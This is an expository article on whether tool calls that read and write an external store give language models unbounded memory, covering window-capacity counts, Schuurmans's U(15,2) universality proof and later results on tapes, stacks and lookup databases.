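# Tool calls as external memory for language models: what they make possible and what limits remain

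## What a language model can hold and what a tool call adds

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. Software picks one fragment and adds it to the end, and the computation starts again. Chat assistants, coding assistants and agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) all run on this loop. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at each step, and a large code repository or a few years of correspondence will exceed that limit. Developers work around it by connecting the model to files and databases that it can read and write. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) asked whether such a connection lets the system perform computations that it otherwise could not. Answering that question first requires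 knowing how much a model can hold without external memory.

### Tokens, weights and the window

The fragments, called tokens, are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) compares model families with vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025).

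Information can be stored in two places. One is the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that turn a passage into probabilities. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so nobody can add information to them while the model is running.

Anything new therefore has to go in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in its Claude documentation, describes this as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself, and calls it a "working memory". Instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's own reasoning all take up space in it. When Schuurmans wrote, 4,096 tokens was a fair example of a limit. Claude Fable 5.2 now has a window of 1 million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*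 page lists 1,050,000. These are hard limits. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface returns an error, and if a current model reaches the limit partway through an answer, the answer stops there.

### The tool-call loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. It cannot open a file. What it can do is write a command in an agreed format, which other software recognises and carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the steps:

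1. A developer sends the model a request that contains the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, which names one tool and fills in the arguments, and generation pauses.
3. The developer's program runs the operation, for instance a database query or a file write.
4. The program sends a new request. It contains the earlier messages, the model's tool call and the result of the operation.
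5. The model continues from there, either with another call or with a final answer.

In the fourth step, the program sends the earlier conversation again because the model keeps nothing between the two requests. The result of the operation is added to the context window as text, and it takes up tokens like everything else there.

An agent can use these tool calls as memory. Suppose it is repairing a program and finds that a login test fails only when the cache is on. With the commands in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it can write a `create` command with the path `/memories/notes.txt` and the text "Login test fails only when cache is on". The developer's program saves the file and returns a one-line confirmation. The agent works for hours, the window fills, and the software around the model clears the window. The model can no longer see the finding, which is now only in the file and uses no tokens.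 But Anthropic adds a standing instruction to every request that offers this tool, telling the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. The model therefore writes a `view` command for `/memories`, gets a listing that includes `notes.txt`, and writes a second `view` command for that file, which returns the sentence about the cache to the window.

A language model that uses tool calls as external memory is part of a system with three parts: the model itself (the controller), which chooses the next command based on what it currently holds; an external store; and a narrow channel that carries commands and replies between them. Computer scientists have studied machines with this structure since the 1930s.

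### Finite-state machines and Turing machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal configurations, called states, and a fixed table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. For example, a machine that reads zeros and ones and reports whether it has read an odd number of ones needs two states, "odd so far" and "even so far", and works on inputs of any length.

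Finite-state machines can't do some other simple tasks either. Suppose a machine reads a string of *n* bits, a separator, and a second string of *n* bits, then has to report whether the two strings match. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard argument that the machine needs at least 2ⁿ states. There are 2ⁿ possible first strings, so if the machine has fewer states, two different first strings must leave it in the same state at the separator. It will then give the same answer for both when the second string matches only one of them, and one of those answers will be wrong. Because 2ⁿ grows without limit, no finite-state machine can do the task for every *n*.

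A Turing machine adds a tape to such a controller. The tape is an endless row of cells, each holding one symbol. At each step, the machine reads the symbol in the current cell, then uses its table to determine which symbol to write there, which way to move by one cell, and which state to enter next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists generally accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that any computer can.

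The controller can be tiny because the power comes from the tape and the ability to go back and change what is on it. Schuurmans uses a known machine with 15 states and two tape symbols, so its table has 30 entries. Given a suitable description on its tape, this machine can imitate any other Turing machine.

### How much a window holds

A language model without tools is a finite-state machine. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) splits a deployed system into three fixed parts: the model, which turns the contents of the window into probabilities; a decoding rule, which picks the next token from them; and a context manager, which chooses what goes into the window. If the decoding is deterministic, for example because it always takes the most probable token, and the manager drops the oldest token once the window is full, then the text in the window at one step completely determines the text at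 the next. The text is therefore the machine's state, and the weights serve as its transition table.

Counting the states is now straightforward. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary and *W* places in the window, there are *V* options for the first place, *V* for the second, and so on, which makes *V* to the power *W*. To express that as storage one takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives *W* × log₂ *V* bits. For round numbers close to today's models, *V* = 100,000 and *W* = 1,000,000:

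- configurations: 100,000^1,000,000, or a one followed by five million zeros;
- storage: 1,000,000 × 16.6 = 16.6 million bits, or about 2 megabytes.

Two megabytes is roughly the size of one phone photograph. Including texts shorter than the full window raises the number of possible texts by about a thousandth of one per cent. Vocabulary size also has little effect, since doubling it adds only one bit per token, whereas doubling the window doubles the total number of bits.

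The numbers a model computes while producing an answer take up far more than 2 megabytes of a chip's memory. They don't add to the count in this description, because the text and the weights together determine all of them.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, made the same count and checked it on a model small enough to write out in full. With two tokens and a window of three places, it had 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts, and they tabulated the probability of passing from each text to each of the others. They also dropped the assumption of deterministic decoding, which most chatbots break. If the software picks tokens at random according to the probabilities, the system becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the present state fixes the odds of the next one. The number of states stays the same, so the randomness adds no memory. They prove that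 such a chain, left to run, settles into a long-run pattern that does not depend on the prompt it started from. Their small model took about 300 steps to settle at an ordinary level of randomness and about 30 at a higher one.

If anything, 2 megabytes is an overestimate, because nearly all of those configurations are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts the full vocabulary only for the first position, and for every later position counts just the tokens that could sensibly come next, which are far fewer. If there were about a hundred of these at each position (a figure chosen only for illustration), a window of a million tokens would hold 6.6 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes.

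These limits also apply to models that don't reread a window of text. State-space models such as Mamba instead keep a fixed-size internal state, and Zubić and colleagues point out that *B* bits of state allow at most 2^*B* configurations, whatever the design. Results on such recurrent models can seem to contradict each other, since some proofs show that they are Turing complete (able to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can) and others that they are finite-state. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces the conflict to arithmetic. Some of the proofs assume numbers with infinitely many digits, which can serve as a Turing machine's tape. The chips that run real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the finite-state result applies to deployed systems.

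The count also sets a threshold for the string-matching argument. Suppose a model with the window above receives a file of 17 million bits piece by piece, keeps nothing outside the window, and must then say whether a second file is identical. There are more possible files than configurations, so some pairs of different files will leave the model in the same configuration, and no training can prevent this.

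### What "unbounded" means

One can fairly object that being finite shouldn't count against a language model, since every real computer is finite too. A laptop with a one-terabyte disk has a fixed number of configurations, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine, but nobody thinks this tells us much about laptops.

Unbounded memory is finite at every moment but can be extended as far as a task needs without changing the controller. When a laptop's disk is full, for example, its owner can attach a larger one, and the same processor and sorting program can then sort longer files. The tape of a Turing machine is unbounded in this sense. In the version that Zubić and colleagues define, only finitely many cells are ever in use, and the size of the controller depends on the algorithm it runs, not on the length of the input.

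Cui and colleagues make the same distinction between one fixed system that handles inputs of every length and a family of ever larger systems, one for each length. They compare the family to electronic circuits. An engineer can design one circuit to add 8-bit numbers, another to add 16-bit numbers, and so on, but no circuit in the series can add the longer numbers that the next one handles.

A language model's context window mostly cannot grow while the model stays unchanged. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) recounts that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on texts of up to 32,768 tokens and reported support for 131,072 after applying two further techniques, YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention. Windows have grown from thousands of tokens to a million in a few years, but each step produced a modified system with a new limit. Some theorists dispute that the transformer, the design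 behind most current models, has a fixed window in principle. Even if it has none, Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) that a single transformer with finite-precision numbers cannot do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length.

An external store passes the test much more easily. In Anthropic's memory tool, `/memories` is only a label, and the developer decides where the files are stored, such as in a folder on one machine or a database spread over many. Replacing the folder with the database doesn't change the model's weights, its context window, or the tool's commands. A file can be far longer than the context window because the `view` command accepts a range of lines, which lets the model read the file in parts.

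For many tasks this distinction doesn't matter, because everything relevant fits easily in a million tokens. It starts to matter when a task keeps growing.

### Three meanings of "unlimited memory"

People who say that tools give a model unlimited memory may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the system has unlimited storage. Meeting it is mostly a matter of buying more disks, which are cheap. Anthropic advises developers to cap the size of memory files and delete old ones, so the limit an agent reaches in practice is often one that a person chose. Storage alone is of little use, though, because an agent that could add lines to an unlimited log but never read them back would still forget everything that left its context window.

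The claim that the system can run any algorithm is stronger, and adding disks is not enough to establish it. That requires a proof about a particular controller and set of commands. Schuurmans gave one for an existing language model with a read-write store. Proofs of this kind concern expressivity, meaning what some setting of a model's weights could compute, and they assume that every step is correct. They may also set no limit on how many tool calls a computation might take, as in the work of Zubić and colleagues.

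Anyone using an agent most needs the model to use its store reliably, which means saving the right things, finding them again and acting on them correctly over a long run. Only measurement can show whether it does. Cui and colleagues state that Turing completeness does not establish whether a model can acquire a solution, generalise it or use it robustly. Reliability is already a problem within the context window. Tests often find that the usable part is shorter than advertised and that success depends on where in the text the relevant passage sits, and Anthropic states that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

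Training matters for this claim, but not for the other two. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact command formats of its own tools, including the memory tool. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than with a custom tool that does the same thing. An agent would therefore do better with the tool it was trained on, even if both tools used the same disk and permitted the same algorithms.

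## How a read-write store makes a fixed model a universal computer

In January 2023, Schuurmans connected Google's trained language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a dictionary. In programming, a dictionary is a store of named values, and a program can look up, change or add entries. Without any change to the model's 540 billion weights, the model and the dictionary together could run any algorithm, given enough time and enough room for entries. The proof remains valid even though much better models have replaced Flan-U-PaLM, because it depends only on the model giving the right output for 29 specific prompts.

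### The cycle

Schuurmans based the design on the stored-instruction computer, which John von Neumann described in 1945. Such a computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Here the model acts as the processor and the dictionary as the memory. One entry, named `op`, holds the next instruction, which is the full text of a prompt. A short Python program runs the following cycle:

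1. It fetches the text stored under `op`, and stops if that text is `halt`.
2. It finds every name marked with `@` in the text and puts the stored value in its place.
3. It sends the finished prompt to the model and receives the model's output.
4. It finds every name marked with `%` in the output and puts the stored value in its place.
5. It finds every assignment of the form `name="value"` in the output and saves the value under that name. Then it makes any changes to counters, such as `i+=1`, and starts again.

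Unlike today's tool-call loop, Schuurmans's program never resends the earlier conversation. Information passes from one call to the next only through the dictionary, which also records how far the computation has got, under `op`. The prompts therefore stay short however long the run lasts, so a model with a small context window can take part in a computation of any length.

### The machine U(15,2)

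Schuurmans had the system imitate a universal Turing machine, which can itself imitate any other Turing machine. A small one is easier to use because it has fewer behaviours to check. Claude Shannon started the search for small universal machines in 1956. Schuurmans used U(15,2), named for its 15 states and two symbols, from Neary and Woods's *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (2009). It was the smallest known universal machine with one tape and two symbols. Schuurmans labelled the states A to O. The machine starts in state A, treats 0 as the blank symbol, and halts if it reads a 1 in state J.

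The machine's table contains no arithmetic, sorting or anything else a user might want, so all of that has to be on the tape. Neary and Woods put an encoded program at the left of the tape and its data at the right. The program is a list of rewriting rules. Each symbol of the data is written as the pair 01 repeated, three times for the first symbol in the alphabet, eleven times for the second, and so on. U(15,2) counts the pairs to find the rule they point to, copies that rule's output to the right end of the data, erases the marks it made while counting, and moves on to the next symbol.

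This is slow. If an ordinary Turing machine needs *t* steps, U(15,2) may need on the order of *t*⁶, because translating the algorithm into rewriting rules can cube the number of steps and running the rules can then square the result. A 1,000-step algorithm could therefore need about 10¹⁸ model calls, ignoring constant factors, which would take over 30 billion years at one call per second. Specialists still count *t*⁶ as efficient. Neary and Woods (2011) recount in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that for many years the smallest known machines all seemed to be exponentially slow.

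### From states to prompts

Schuurmans wrote one prompt for each of the 15 states. In state A, the machine should do the following:

- on reading 0, write 0, move right and go to state B;
- on reading 1, write 1, move right and stay in state A.

The prompt for state A has three lines after the opening that all 15 prompts share. The first, `result = " op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "`, sets the default instructions, which apply when the current cell holds a 0. The entry `i` holds the position of the machine's head. So `%[i]="0"` writes a 0 in the current cell, `i+=1` moves the head one cell to the right, and `op="%[B]"` makes the prompt for state B the next instruction.

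The second line replaces the default if the cell holds a 1: `if @[@[i]]==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "`. Each tape cell is a dictionary entry named by a number, and the software fills in the double `@` in two stages. If `i` is 42, it first gets `@[42]` and then the symbol in cell 42. The software keeps track of the address, so the model never receives the number 42. It receives text that begins with either `if 0==1` or `if 1==1`.

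The third line, `$result`, prompts the model for the final value. The model has to work out whether the condition holds and then copy the correct one of two strings that are both in the prompt.

The shared opening consists of 13 worked examples in the same format, taken from the machine itself. The prompt therefore already contains the correct answer for 13 of the 29 cases, and the model could copy it. In the other 16, the model has to extend the pattern to strings that the examples don't cover.

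All 15 prompts match the table Neary and Woods published. Schuurmans's printed table mistakenly shows state G moving right on a 0, where the original machine moves left. The prompt for G correctly specifies a left move, so the error doesn't affect the proof.

### Three steps on a small tape

Suppose cells 0, 1 and 2 hold the symbols 1, 0 and 0, and the machine starts in state A with its head on cell 0. This tape is too short to encode a program, but it is long enough to show how the dictionary changes.

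| | Symbol read | `op` | `i` | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | prompt A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 1 | prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | prompt B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 0 | prompt C | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

**Step 1.** The software fetches prompt A. Since `i` is 0 and cell 0 holds a 1, the condition becomes `if 1==1`, which is true. The model outputs `op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1`. The software replaces `%[A]` with the text of prompt A and `%[i]` with 0. It then saves the prompt text in `op` and the 1 in cell 0, and raises `i` to 1. Because it replaces `%[i]` before raising `i`, the 1 goes into the cell that the machine has just read.

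**Step 2.** Cell 1 holds a 0, so the condition becomes `if 0==1`, which is false, and the default applies. The software writes a 0 in cell 1, raises `i` to 2 and stores prompt B under `op`.

**Step 3.** Prompt B has a different default, which is to write a 1, move right and go to state C. Cell 2 holds a 0, so the default applies again and the 0 becomes a 1, the first change to the tape.

The head is now on cell 3, which has no entry in the dictionary. When the software looks up the cell, it creates an entry with the blank value, 0. The memory grows as the dictionary gets longer, while the model and the 15 prompts stay the same. On a 0, state C writes a 0, moves left and goes to state G. The machine is then back on cell 2, where it reads the 1 it wrote a moment ago.

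### Why 29 checks are enough

Schuurmans used induction on the number of cycles, because testing whole runs cannot prove the result when there are infinitely many possible tapes and some computations never end. At the start, the dictionary and the Turing machine agree on the symbol in every cell, the head position and the state. If they agree at the start of any cycle and the model returns the correct string, the software makes the same change as the Turing machine, so they also agree at the start of the next cycle. They therefore agree for ever, provided that the model is right in every case that can arise.

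The number of cases is small because each prompt depends only on the current state and symbol. The head's position and the rest of the tape don't affect it, so the set of possible prompts is the same however long the tape is. The machine's table has 30 entries, but state F does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so its prompt has no condition and needs only one check. Schuurmans sent the model all 29 prompts and printed the outputs, which were all correct.

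The argument also needs the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature zero decoding is deterministic, so a prompt that produced the right output once will produce it every time. At a higher temperature, 29 correct answers would only be a sample. The model might still have a tiny chance of error at each step, in which case a long enough run would eventually produce a wrong symbol, and one is enough to break the agreement between the dictionary and the machine. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) adds that any other random seeds that affect the output must be fixed too.

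The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. Cui and colleagues correctly object that Schuurmans gives experimental evidence but no construction showing how a transformer carries out the steps. The missing construction matters to anyone who wants to know why the model succeeds. It seems to matter much less for the claim about this one model, because checking a deterministic program on every input it can receive shows what it does on those inputs. Qiao and colleagues credit Chen and Liu (2026) with since providing explicit constructions for models with added memory, and prove a similar result themselves for agents with memory and simple tools.

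Because the result comes from checking one model's outputs, it doesn't carry over to a different model, or to the same model after more training. Reaching the same conclusion in either case requires running the 29 prompts again.

### How brittle it was

Schuurmans reports that some of the large language models he considered failed, and that getting 29 correct answers took a good deal of prompt engineering. The notation is terse and unpleasant for people to read, but compactness seemed essential to getting correct results.

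Conditions caused the most trouble. The model could not reliably answer prompts that wrote a state in the natural way, as "if the symbol is 1, do this, else do that", so each prompt instead sets a default and then overwrites it.

The same weakness ruled out a smaller machine, U(6,4), which Neary and Woods also published. It has six states and four symbols, and so only 24 combinations. But a state that has to tell four symbols apart needs three conditions in a row, and Schuurmans couldn't get the model to handle them directly. The simulation worked only after he added "phantom" states so that each prompt had a single condition, and the result was much harder to follow than U(15,2).

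Earlier versions of the work used an even simpler system, Rule 110, which is a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has just eight cases. But to imitate an arbitrary Turing machine, Rule 110 needs a starting row with a pattern that repeats forever. Schuurmans thought U(15,2) was more convincing because its tape starts with a finite amount of writing.

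These difficulties came from the models of the time, and Schuurmans expected better models to reduce them. The following year, he and his colleagues got Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply 2,027 rules correctly from a single prompt, in a proof that used no external store. Brittleness made the 29 prompts in the earlier proof hard to find, but it doesn't weaken that proof once someone has found them.

### Does the model do any of the work?

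A table with 29 entries could replace Flan-U-PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. For each prompt that can occur, the table would list the string that the model returns, so the system would behave in exactly the same way on every tape.

The model also appears to do little computation in each cycle. The software stores the tape, tracks the head, does the counting, looks up the symbol, fetches the next prompt and detects when to stop. Except in state F, where it has no choice to make, the model chooses between two strings based entirely on a symbol that the software has just looked up and put in the prompt.

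Cui and colleagues warn more generally that if nobody restricts the software around a model, the whole system can become "trivially powerful". Software that can run Python programs, for example, makes the system Turing complete whatever the model does. Schuurmans partly concedes this in the 2024 paper, which describes the earlier result as "weakened by the use of external control mechanisms". These mechanisms are the parsers, which do work that the model might have done.

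Schuurmans anticipated this problem and limited the outside software to finite-state operations, such as searching text for a fixed pattern or adding two numbers digit by digit. Addition is finite-state because it only requires storing whether to carry a 1. Unlimited nesting of the `@` substitutions would have broken this restriction, but the prompts never nest them more than two deep. The software therefore isn't itself a universal computer, as a Python interpreter would be.

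This defence is weaker than it looks. A Turing machine's controller is itself finite-state, so restricting the program to finite-state doesn't settle how much it contributes. Neary and Woods's survey describes a Turing machine, built by Margenstern and Pavlotskaya, that has only five instructions and becomes universal when coupled to a finite-state helper. The smallest machines known in 2009 to be universal without a helper had 22 instructions. In Schuurmans's system, a slightly longer parser could evaluate `0==1` and `1==1` itself, leaving the model with nothing to do.

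A better reply is that the lookup-table objection applies to every computer. An ordinary processor without its memory is also a finite-state machine, and a large enough table could in principle replace it, but people still say that the processor computes.

Another strength of Schuurmans's proof is that it uses an existing model with ordinary finite-precision weights and relies on prompts alone. Earlier proofs about neural networks usually used weights chosen to suit the argument, and often assumed numbers with unlimited precision. They showed that some network could be universal, but not whether a network that a company had trained for other purposes could be.

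A store that the model can read and write therefore removes the finite-state limit, and an existing model can serve as the controller without retraining. However, this requires very little of the model. Running U(15,2) takes no knowledge of the algorithm on the tape, so a model could pass all 29 checks and still be unable to devise a method for multiplying two numbers. Someone else would first have to write the method and encode it.

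Later work suggests that the model itself can contribute even less. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested untrained networks with random weights. They trained a separate encoder and decoder to translate between the symbols of a universal system and the network's inputs and outputs. Above a minimum size, which differed between designs, the random networks applied all 1,857 of the system's rules correctly. The trained encoder and decoder account for part of this result, much as the parsers did in the 2023 work.

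Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds "programmability", the ease with which a person can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. With a trained model, Llama 4, they could describe the task in ordinary language and let an automated search revise the prompt whenever the model got a rule wrong. They also argue that an inherent computational limit can't explain language models' failures at planning or logic, since a suitable prompt must exist. That is correct for a system with unbounded memory, but someone still has to find the prompt, and Schuurmans's trouble with if-then-else shows how hard even a simple one could be to find.

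## Which tools add memory and which do not

The dictionary in Schuurmans's proof could grow without limit, and the system could overwrite any entry in it. Many tools that developers give language models lack one or both of these properties. A calculator stores nothing between calls. A search index stores a lot, but the model can't change it. The memory a tool adds depends on what it stores between calls and which commands it accepts.

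| Tool | What it keeps between calls | What a command can do | What it adds to a model with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | nothing | one sum of limited size | no memory |
| Notepad of fixed size | a fixed number of bits | read or overwrite | that number of bits |
| Read-only database | facts the model can't change | look up one item | facts, but no room for working |
| Stack | an unlimited pile of items | add or remove the top item | more than any fixed memory, less than a tape |
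| Tape | an unlimited row of cells | read, write, move one cell | any computation |
| Code interpreter | varies | run any program | any computation, even in one call |

### Tools with a fixed amount of memory

Zubić and colleagues model the language model as a finite-state controller. It reads its input once from left to right, then at each step outputs a token, issues a tool command or halts. The tool has a finite set *M* of possible memory contents and finitely many commands and replies. The current contents and the command determine the new contents and the reply.

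The smallest example has one bit of memory, which records whether the controller's input contains an odd number of ones. The command `query` returns the bit, and `flip` reverses it.

The controller could keep track of that bit itself, and the same holds for any tool of this kind. In the general proof, a new controller has states that are pairs (*s*, *m*), where *s* is a state of the old controller and *m* is what the tool's memory would contain. When the old controller would issue a command, the new one instead looks up the tool's reply in its own table and updates both *s* and *m*. By induction on the number of steps, the two controllers produce the same output. The number of pairs is the number of old states times |*M*|, so the new controller needs about log₂ |*M*| more bits. It is still finite-state, so it still can't match strings of every length.

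Zubić and colleagues summarise this by saying that finite-state tools add "(almost) nothing". That is right about which kinds of task become possible, but it could mislead readers about how much memory the tools add. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, so a controller would need 8 trillion more bits of internal state to replace it. For a developer who can't change the model, the disk adds about 480,000 times as much memory as a million-token window holds, though still not enough for inputs of every length.

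The proof requires the commands and the rule to be finite, as well as the memory. If a tool had one bit of memory but could set it by any rule at all, it could set the bit to 1 exactly when the input describes a program that eventually halts. No Turing machine can determine this for every program. If a tool accepted commands of any length and could run for any length of time before replying, one call could carry out an enormous computation, even if the tool kept nothing afterwards. A code interpreter works like this, so how much it stores between calls is a poor guide to what it can compute.

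### One unbounded tape

The tape in the second half of the paper has simple commands. `read` returns the symbol in the current cell, `write` replaces it, and `move_left` and `move_right` move the head by one cell. The list of commands is finite, as before, and only the length of the tape is unlimited.

For any Turing machine, Zubić and colleagues construct a controller that carries out the same computation with this tool. The controller holds the machine's current state, the last symbol it read, and a marker for what it is about to do: read, write, move or print. It simulates each step of the machine as follows:

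1. It issues `read` and receives a symbol.
2. It finds the entry for that state and symbol in the machine's table, which gives a new symbol, a direction and a new state.
3. It issues `write` with the new symbol, then a move command if the machine moves.
4. It replaces the stored state with the new one.

After each round, the tape matches the Turing machine's tape and the controller holds the machine's state. This follows by the same kind of induction that Schuurmans used. When the machine halts, the controller prints the answer one symbol at a time. The number of controller states is proportional to the number of machine states times the number of tape symbols. For U(15,2), the small universal machine from Schuurmans's proof, a few hundred controller states would be enough, so storing the current state would take under 10 bits.

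Unlike Schuurmans, Zubić and colleagues are free to design the controller, and they show that a one-layer state-space model can serve as one. Its internal state is a row of numbers with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and each reply from the tape selects a matrix that moves the 1 to the position for the next state. This requires a "selective" model such as Mamba, where the matrix can depend on the latest input.

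The equality test, which checks whether two *n*-bit strings match, takes at least 2ⁿ states without a store. With the tape, one controller works for every *n* and holds at most one bit of the data at a time. It marks the first unmarked bit of the first string, remembers whether that bit was 0 or 1, and moves right to the first unmarked bit of the second string. If the bits agree, it marks that one too and goes back for the next bit of the first string. Once it has marked the whole first string, it checks that the second has no bits left over.

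The controller needs about 2*n* moves for each bit, though, so two strings of a million bits take around 2 trillion commands. Zubić and colleagues set no limit on time and don't address whether training would produce such a controller.

The theorem also depends on the tape starting with the input already on it. The controller finishes reading its input before it issues any command, and by then it is in one of a finite number of states. If the tape started blank, everything afterwards would depend only on that state, so two inputs that led to the same state would get the same answer, however much tape was available. An agent that read a very long document before taking any notes would have a similar problem. It has to take notes as it reads or be able to go back to the document.

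### Between a fixed memory and a tape

Zubić and colleagues leave counters, stacks and write-only stores to future work. Textbook results cover much of this topic for machines that can use the store while they read the input.

A write-only store adds no memory. It replies "ok" to every command, so the controller would behave the same way if the store threw everything away.

A stack gives access only to the item added most recently, so it returns a string in reverse order. A finite-state machine with one stack can check whether the second of two strings is the first one reversed, at any length, but not whether the two are identical. Two stacks can do anything a tape can, because one can hold everything to the left of the tape head and the other everything to the right. With one counter, a machine can check that a string has as many ones as zeros, and with two it can carry out any computation,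 though extremely slowly.

Theorists had combined small fixed-precision networks with growing memory before anyone worked on tool calls. The 2021 paper *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* proves that 54 neurons, with memory modules that add neurons as needed, can simulate a universal Turing machine. The simulation takes time proportional to the simulated machine's running time.

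Some agent systems are built around a stack. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model with two tools, `call` and `return`. With `call`, the model hands a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and the software sets the current text aside. With `return`, the copy passes back its answer, and the software discards the copy's working. Copies can call further copies, so the stack of texts can become very deep, but the model only sees the top one.

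Yang and colleagues prove that with a window of *S* tokens, this system can solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve in time exponential in *S*. Without the two tools, the same window is enough only for problems that take up to roughly *S*² steps. The proof breaks a long computation into small questions, each about one cell of the tape at one step. Each question takes very little text to answer, but the pile of unfinished questions may become exponentially deep, and the model may have to answer the same question many times.

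The theorem requires *S* to be at least the length of the input, because every copy may need the whole problem in its window. The window therefore has to grow with the input, and the result doesn't show that a model with a fixed window becomes universal. As Yang and colleagues point out, recursion doesn't help find a fact in a document that is too long to fit in the window.

They also tested the idea on 4×4 Go positions. They trained three small transformers of the same size to reproduce an exact solver's search, then gave them positions that needed longer searches than any in training. The recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model that could erase parts of its text and 1.0% for one that wrote everything in one continuous text.

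### A database that the model can only read

Looking things up is probably the most familiar use of tools. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares looking up facts with training them into a model's weights. A later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

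In their setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". The limit on memorising comes from counting:

- A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bP*) different settings.
- If attribute *a* has *V*ₐ possible values, one person's record can take as many forms as the product of all the *V*ₐ. For *N* people, the number of possible databases is that product to the power *N*.
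- To be able to memorise any of these databases, the model needs a different setting for each. Taking logarithms, *bP* must be at least *N* times the sum of the log₂ *V*ₐ.

The experiments used 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Storing one of each takes 2.8 + 14.0 + 7.7 + 6.6 bits, or about 31.2 bits per person and 7.8 bits per fact. Each weight can store a limited number of bits, so the number of weights has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues cite measurements of about 2 usable bits per weight, which would mean about four weights per fact. Real facts are often related, so they take fewer bits to store. When the researchers made members of the same family more likely to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation, smaller models were enough.

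A model that looks facts up doesn't need to grow in this way. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight blocks (the repeated layers of the design) that can answer questions about any such database. It identifies the attribute from the wording of the question, writes the matching opening of a query, copies in the name from the question, and then copies the database's reply into the answer. The number of weights depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people or values. The same weights work for every database, whereas a memorising model needs new weights for each one.

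The construction assumes that questions and queries have fixed wordings and a maximum length. "Unlimited" therefore means as many people as there are possible names that fit within that length. With names of up to ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are around 10⁵⁰ possible names.

To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers trained small two-block transformers from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights. They recorded the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Models that memorised needed about eight more weights for each extra fact, or roughly one weight per bit. The required size of models with the database also grew at first, but levelled off at around 1,000 facts.

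The levelling-off marks a change in what the models had learned. With fewer than about 1,000 facts, the tool-using models mostly memorised the database they trained on. Given a database of new facts, they did worse than a model that always gives the same answer. With more facts, they learned a general method for writing queries, which worked on databases they had never seen. So giving a model a lookup tool during training doesn't guarantee that it learns to look things up, because memorising a small enough set of facts is an easier way to get the training examples right.

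Houliston and colleagues then took six existing models, ranging from a SmolLM 2 with 135 million weights to a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and trained them further on between 500 and 50,000 facts. They tracked general ability with HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four ways to continue a passage. Scores fell when models memorised the facts. The small models declined most, and the large ones declined beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query the database kept almost all their ability, and with 500 facts each kept at least 98% of its original score. They learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps.

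The paper attributes the damage partly to limited capacity, but its figures suggest that capacity plays a small part. Fifty thousand facts at 7.8 bits each come to 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, they would take up about 195,000 weights, or 0.15% of the smallest model. The paper also proposes that training on the new facts disturbed weights the model used for other things. This seems more likely, and it fits the finding that most of the damage came early in training. A gentler training method might therefore avoid some of the damage, but it wouldn't change the limit on how many facts the weights can hold.

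### Why unlimited recall is not unlimited working memory

Using the pair construction for finite tools to absorb a read-only database adds no bits to the controller's state. The database's contents never change, so *M* has only one element, and log₂ 1 is 0. The facts go into the controller's fixed table instead, where they play the same part as facts stored in a model's weights. A model can look up two birth dates and work out the difference, but that difference exists only in its window. If the software clears the window, the model has to work it out again.

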